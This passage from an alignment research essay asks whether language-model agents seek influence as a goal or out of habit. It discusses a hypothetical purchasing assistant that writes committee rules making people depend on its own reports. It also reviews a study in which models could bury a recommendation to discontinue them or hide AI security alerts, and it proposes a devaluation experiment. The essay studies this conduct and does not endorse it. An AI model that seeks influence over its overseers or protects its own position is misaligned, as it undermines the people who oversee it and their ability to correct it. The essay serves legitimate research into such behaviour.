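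The familiar cues can also appear when there is no influence to gain. For example, the manager may want sample rules for a made-up committee to use in a training course. A planner would have no reason to favour itself in these rules, but a model acting from habit would still include the clause.

An opening for influence can also lack the familiar cues. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to set the order of overnight computer jobs, and whichever job finishes first supplies the figures for the morning's purchasing decisions. A planner would put its own job first. An assistant with only a habit would probably choose an order for technical reasons, because the request doesn't resemble a story about secretaries and ministers.

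The sceptic thinks copied patterns don't amount to influence-seeking, and expects the drafts to depend mostly on the tone of the request. On this view, the assistant should favour other people's reports about as often as its own over many drafts.

| Change | Goal of gaining influence | Influence-seeking habit | Copied patterns with no common direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence becomes worthless | Drops the clause | Keeps the clause | Seldom favours itself before or after |
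| Usual means stops working | Switches at once | Switches after failing, if at all | Usually accepts the block |
| Familiar cues, no influence to gain | Writes neutral rules | Writes the clause | Follows the tone of the request |
| Influence to gain, no familiar cues | Takes the opening | Misses it | Misses it or leaves it alone |

A planner and a habitual system may both switch to another means when the usual one stops working. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks up to a door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, then notices his mistake and goes to another door. His recovery looks just like planning, and only his first approach reveals the habit. A tester should therefore announce the ban on product names before asking for the rules, and look at the first draft.

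Failure to take an opening may also wrongly suggest that the assistant has no goal, because a planner may not have noticed the opening. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives an extreme case in which a mouse that can only wander at random counts as pursuing cheese if we compare it only with the best it is capable of. So anyone who uses the overnight jobs as a test has to check that the assistant can explain the opening when asked.

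Abel and Ho's work also suggests testing two aims together. Suppose a rat has learned one route that leads to a large cheese and a small blue one, and another that leads to the same large cheese and a small pink one. If it averaged the two habits, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. A rat with the goal of getting all three would plan a new route. Similarly, an assistant with separate habits of pleasing the manager and promoting its reports might write a clause too vague to do either, while a planner would look for a draft that did both.

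### A learned map of what usually follows

A system can pass a devaluation test without planning. It might store a successor representation, which is a learned map of the states it can expect to reach from where it is now. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as

M(*s*, *s*′) = expected sum over future steps *t* of γᵗ × [1 if the system is in *s*′ at step *t* + 1, otherwise 0]

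Here *s* is the present state, *s*′ is a possible later one, and γ makes distant visits count for less. The system can then work out the value of its present state by multiplying each entry in the map by the current reward R for that later state:

V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s*′) × R(*s*′)

Suppose the assistant's map gives 0.6 for the path from a rulebook with the clause to a committee that depends on the assistant's reports. If that dependence has a reward, R, of 10, the rulebook has a value of 6. If R falls to 0, the rulebook's value does too, without any new experience of writing rules. But if the clause stops leading to dependence, perhaps because the chair now decides what the committee reads, the map still has 0.6 for that path. The assistant would keep writing a useless clause until experience corrected the map.

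Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Momennejad and others looked for this pattern in people. Participants learned two sequences, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then relearned only the second half of each sequence, without seeing the starting points again. The experimenters had swapped the two amounts for some participants and the paths leading to them for others. In both cases, the starting point that used to lead to $1 was now the better choice.

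A learner that had stored only a value for each starting point would choose wrongly after either change, while a planner would choose correctly after both. A learner with a successor representation would adjust to the new amounts but not to the new paths. People adjusted to both changes, but did significantly better with the new amounts. Momennejad and others concluded that people combine planning with a learned map. Carvalho and colleagues mention a simpler explanation, that people learn that certain states go together, so new information about a later state also corrects what they expect from the starting point.

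The original devaluation experiments changed only the value of the food, so a rat with a learned map could have passed them. A goal in the sense used here must also respond to changes in the means, whereas a learned map responds only to changes in the outcome's value. A language model could learn something like this map from text, because many stories link writing the minutes to gaining influence without describing the steps between. A test of the purchasing assistant therefore has to change how influence can be gained as well as how valuable it is.

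### Keys that open nothing

The clearest published example of a model responding to a cue that leads nowhere comes from a simple navigation task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could move through a grid to a goal, one square at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, including the walls, its own position and the goal. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls. Its performance didn't change significantly when the experimenters rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was responding to the layout of the problem rather than to details such as whether the goal lay to the left or the right.

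The experimenters then added keys to the grids. In one set, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. In another, they removed the door but left the key in place. In a third, two routes of equal length led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. They ran about 100 attempts of each kind and compared the third set with matching grids that had no key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
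|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

Either good planning or a habit of fetching keys would explain the perfect score on the grids with a door. The grids without a door separate the two explanations, because the key has no use there. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always suppress the association.

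This looks like a schema, roughly "pick up the key, because keys open the way forward". The schema suits many games whose details differ, but here the model sometimes applied it when the key had no use. The model still pursued its task, since it nearly always reached the goal and left the useless key alone in 83 per cent of runs. Planning and habit seem to have operated together, with habit sometimes overriding the plan.

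About 97 per cent of moves in those grids were the best available, so wrong moves were rare, and some of them would take the model closer to the key by chance. An agent that didn't care about keys would pick one up about half the time when two routes were equal, so 67.3 per cent is a moderate preference. Taking a free key might also be sensible for an agent that wasn't sure whether it would need one, especially as the prompt had explained what keys and doors were. The runs with no door and only one sensible destination are therefore better evidence of habit.

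Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and these identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were right on the reconstructed one, so many mistakes may have come from a poor map of the grid rather than a weak goal. Another classifier predicted all five of the model's next moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing, so the model seems to have encoded at least a rough plan. However, altering the model's activity at a single layer didn't reliably change its moves, so the experimenters couldn't show that these maps and plans caused its moves.

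### Threats, conflicts and calendar dates

The grid had no people in it and nothing to control. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested 23 language models in 11 office scenarios, several of which gave the model a chance to protect its own position. In one, an AI system that ranks messages for a chief executive could bury a recommendation to discontinue it. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert about AI. The researchers call such behaviour unsanctioned, meaning that the model acts on its own in a way people would disapprove of.

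They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected 628,653 samples. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that pursues a goal:

- whether the instructions gave the AI a goal
- whether that goal clashed with what people wanted
- whether the AI faced replacement or restriction
- whether people would review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
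- whether its written reasoning was private.

The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the section where the model wrote its reasoning.

To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much better they could predict the models' behaviour with the strategic features alone (S), with the others alone (N), and with all 12 (A). The share of the explanation that belongs to the strategic features is then

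share = (S − N + A) / (2A)

If the strategic features alone improved the prediction by 60 units, the other features alone by 50, and all of them together by 100, the strategic features' share of the improvement would be (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55 per cent. The actual share was slightly over half, and most of the 17 models with enough data fell between 30 and 70 per cent. More capable models weren't clearly more strategic overall, though they tended to react more to a clash of goals.

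An even split doesn't clearly favour either main view. Someone who thinks exploiting new openings requires goals can point out that a system with no interest in outcomes shouldn't react to threats or conflicts. But threats and conflicts are common in stories about AI, so they could also trigger a habit. Some of the reactions counted as unsanctioned were harmless, too. In a scenario about buying computer chips, for example, the newest Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email.

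Whether the action would work is a better test, because it matters to a planner however dramatic the scenario is. In the committee example, the clause scores −1 if it has no chance of success, no matter how much influence is worth. Järviniemi and colleagues found that whether an action would work had only a small effect. They interpret this as some evidence that the consequences of an action drove the models less than the parts of the story that stand out. This supports the habit view, but the researchers note that they don't know whether the models understood which actions would work. They also note that this information was often less prominent than the conflicts and threats, which could take up several paragraphs.

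A planner multiplies the chance of success by the value of the outcome, so a clash of goals should affect its behavior a lot when the action would work and hardly at all when it wouldn't. A habit triggered by the clash should be about equally strong in both cases. The study's main analysis doesn't test for this difference because it adds up a separate effect for each feature, but the researchers have published their data, so others could.

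Some of the study's results also support the sceptic. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. Direct instructions to behave well were among the strongest influences on what the models did. But, as with Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the rates are weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary work. The most capable models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also well behind the best ones now.

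### Chess without search

Chess shows how well a system can deal with new situations without explicit planning. Most strong chess programs search: they try out possible moves and replies before choosing. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 10 million games in which Stockfish, which searches, had evaluated the moves. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, chose its moves without searching and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. There are far too many chess positions to memorise, so it must have handled many that it had never seen.

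This result gives some support to the view that habits could be enough. Stockfish used planning to produce the training examples, but the network that learned from them could play well without searching. Human text is also full of the results of planning, and a language model might learn from ambitious officials in the same way. An objector can reply that the rules and aim of chess never changed.

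Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a similar network on stranger positions. They excluded from its training every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position with two bishops of one side on the same colour of square. In puzzles of the excluded kinds, the network chose Stockfish's top move 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent in ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were still legal, but only 2 per cent were Stockfish's top move. The network's ability to make legal moves carried over much further than its ability to choose good ones. Similarly, a model with a habit of seeking influence might write a proper-looking clause for an unfamiliar institution without gaining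 any influence from it.

Mészáros and colleagues also used a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Black can't win by checkmate, so its goal is to capture every white piece instead. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because its search is built around checkmate, so the researchers had to use a modified version. A system can therefore plan far ahead without being able to change its goal.

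A network without a separate search may also still be planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with the program's search switched off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version couldn't. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity predicted with 92 per cent accuracy which move the player should make *after* the opponent's reply.

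They then replaced the activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this to the square where the later move would land reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Even the most important of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect. The network was therefore using information about a future move to choose the present one, at least in hard puzzles. This shows that training can produce look-ahead that nobody built in, though Leela learned from games against itself, so the result doesn't establish that Ruoss and colleagues' network also looks ahead.

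A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the Leela network had the winning move but the network output a different one. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the later layers favoured safer play. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the correct move above the one the network played. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safer play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

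Anyone who saw only the moves would have concluded that the network couldn't find the winning line. A purchasing assistant could similarly work out that a contract clause would bring it influence but leave it out, because training had usually rewarded caution. It would seem to have no goal of gaining influence until something weakened its caution.

### Habitual aims and planned means

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from a habit, a goal or both at once. Cushman and Morris, in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), found that people can choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Habit is faster than planning and takes less effort, but it is slower to adapt. A person choosing among hundreds of possible goals can avoid most of the effort of planning by selecting one out of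 habit and planning only for that one.

For the committee, this suggests that the assistant could get its aim from a schema and work out the means by reasoning. The manager's request resembles cases in which someone made others depend on their information, so the assistant aims to do the same. It then reads the company's procedures, works out what the legal department will accept and drafts a suitable clause. Like the habit of adopting a character, this would answer Soares's point about obstacles. The assistant would still miss the opening in the overnight jobs, because nothing there would trigger the aim.

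Such a system would respond to new information in the opposite way from one with a learned map. If the usual clause stopped working, it would find another route. If the committee's advice became worthless, the system would still try to make the committee depend on it, because it chose that aim by habit, not for its value.

However, habit may only suggest an aim and leave the decision to deliberation. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, report eight experiments on how options come to mind. People tended to think of options that are valuable in general, even when these didn't suit the task, and then chose among them by their value in the particular case. An assistant that worked this way would think of making the committee depend on it, notice that the committee no longer matters, and write neutral rules. It would pass the devaluation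 test, but habit would still limit which openings it considered.

A single network can produce both habitual and goal-directed behavior. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a network for a simulated robot, with an internal variable they call the robot's intention. When the robot acted by habit, the network picked the variable's value at random from a fixed distribution. When the robot had a goal, the network adjusted the value until the predicted outcome matched the goal. The same part of the network turned the variable into movements in both cases, so the robot could use its habitual skills to reach goals it had never trained for. Researchers may therefore not find separate parts for habits and goals inside a language model.

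### Why behaviour settles so little

A proposal from November 2026 comes closest to a devaluation experiment for a language-model agent. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) ask when we can learn about a psychiatric condition from an experiment on an AI agent. One of their examples is compulsive behaviour, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. The person may have unusually strong habits, or trouble acting on what they know about outcomes.

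In their proposed experiment, which nobody has run, an agent earns rewards by giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenters then make the reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it is worthless. They test both copies without feedback, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats. If strong habits are the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and its knowledge of which response earns which reward should be intact. If the agent has trouble using its knowledge of outcomes, both copies should keep responding and both should have less of that knowledge.

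Schulz and Scheuber warn that the responses alone would do little to settle the question, because a system can solve such a simple task in many ways. Their example comes from research on learned helplessness, in which dogs that received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. But it was also possible that animals are passive under long stress by default and learn to overcome this by having control. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

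An experiment distinguished the two explanations by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they turned a wheel to end their own shocks. Under the first explanation, these rats should have coped well later because they had control. But in a new task a day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This result supported the second explanation with evidence that behaviour alone hadn't been able to provide.

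Language models are harder to test than rats because they have read about the behaviour under test. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The first is a told copy, a copy of the model that reads a description of the training but doesn't go through it. If it behaves like the trained copy, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from that of reading about it. The second is a forecast, in which models from other developers read the text the agent will be given and predict the result. If they predict it correctly, the agent may only be continuing the text the way such text usually continues. None of the 43 published studies Schulz and Scheuber reviewed used either check.

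### A devaluation test for the purchasing assistant

A test of the purchasing assistant could combine this design with a change of route:

1. Train copies of one model on many shared tasks in which they earn more reward when others rely on their reports. Train some briefly and some at length. Give control copies the same tasks and equally many rewards, but make the rewards independent of reliance.
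2. Write several hundred requests for committee rules and a report template, with different companies and wording. In each one, make the audit team's reports as good as the assistant's, so that favouring the assistant doesn't simply improve the rules.
3. Continue with the copies that favour their own reports more often than the audit team's, and more often than the control copies do.
4. Before the request, show one group of copies a notice that the company will ignore this committee's advice. Show another group the same notice about a different committee. This matches the rats that acquired an aversion to a food they hadn't worked for.
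5. Tell a third group that the chair will choose what this committee reads, whatever the rules say, and prefers reports that follow the template. The clause no longer works, but the template offers another route.
6. Collect one draft in each run and don't reply to it. Have graders who don't know the group record whose reports the rules and the template favour.
7. In fresh copies of the same conversations, ask what effect the clause would have and whether the committee's advice matters. An assistant that hasn't understood the notice can't show whether it would act on it.

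If the clause appears in about 40 per cent of drafts at first, the four possibilities predict roughly these rates:

| What produces the clause | Notice about another committee | This committee's advice ignored | Chair chooses the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of useful influence | 40% | 3% | 3% |
| Learned map | 40% | 3% | 38% |
| Habitual aim, planned means | 40% | 38% | 3% |
| Habit of writing the clause | 40% | 38% | 38% |

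The exact figures are invented, but each row has a different pattern. When the chair chooses the sources, an assistant that plans its means should also start to shape the template in its own favour. The table assumes that a system with a goal wants influence as a means to something else. A system that valued a committee's reliance for its own sake would keep the clause even if nobody acted on the committee's advice, so it would look like it had a habitual aim. The requests about a training course and overnight jobs would help distinguish the two, because a system that wanted reliance for its own sake should seek it even without the familiar cues.

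The training in the first step makes the behaviour common enough to measure. With 500 drafts in each group, differences of more than about 6 percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. If the clause appeared in only 1 per cent of drafts, the test would need about 4,700 drafts per group to have a good chance of detecting that a notice had halved the rate. At one draft in 10,000, it would need about 470,000 per group, and two such groups would require more drafts than Järviniemi and colleagues' whole study. Because the copies are trained to show the tendency, the result may not apply to an assistant that developed it by accident.

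The notices could also make the assistant suspect a test. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, whether an action would work affected how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested about as much as a clash of goals did. A change in the clause could then reflect suspicion instead of a goal. The experimenters should record any mention of being tested and compare the groups again without those runs, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

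A told copy and forecasts from other models would help to interpret the results, but the results may still be ambiguous. An ambitious official in a story would also drop the clause, so other models would probably predict that it will disappear. If it did disappear, that would show that the behaviour is sensitive to outcomes, but not whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character. If the clause stayed even though every model predicted it would disappear, the case for a habit would be much stronger.

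The last step would be to look for a part of the network that links such requests directly to the clause, and switch it off without changing the request. If a habit had been overriding the assistant's knowledge that the committee didn't matter, the assistant should now stop writing the clause for powerless committees, though it might still write it for powerful ones. When Sandmann and colleagues similarly weakened a chess network's preference for safe play, its planned moves reappeared. As Schulz and Scheuber note, though, current networks seldom have parts that separate so neatly, and switching off a pathway that serves both habits and goals wouldn't show which of them produced the clause.
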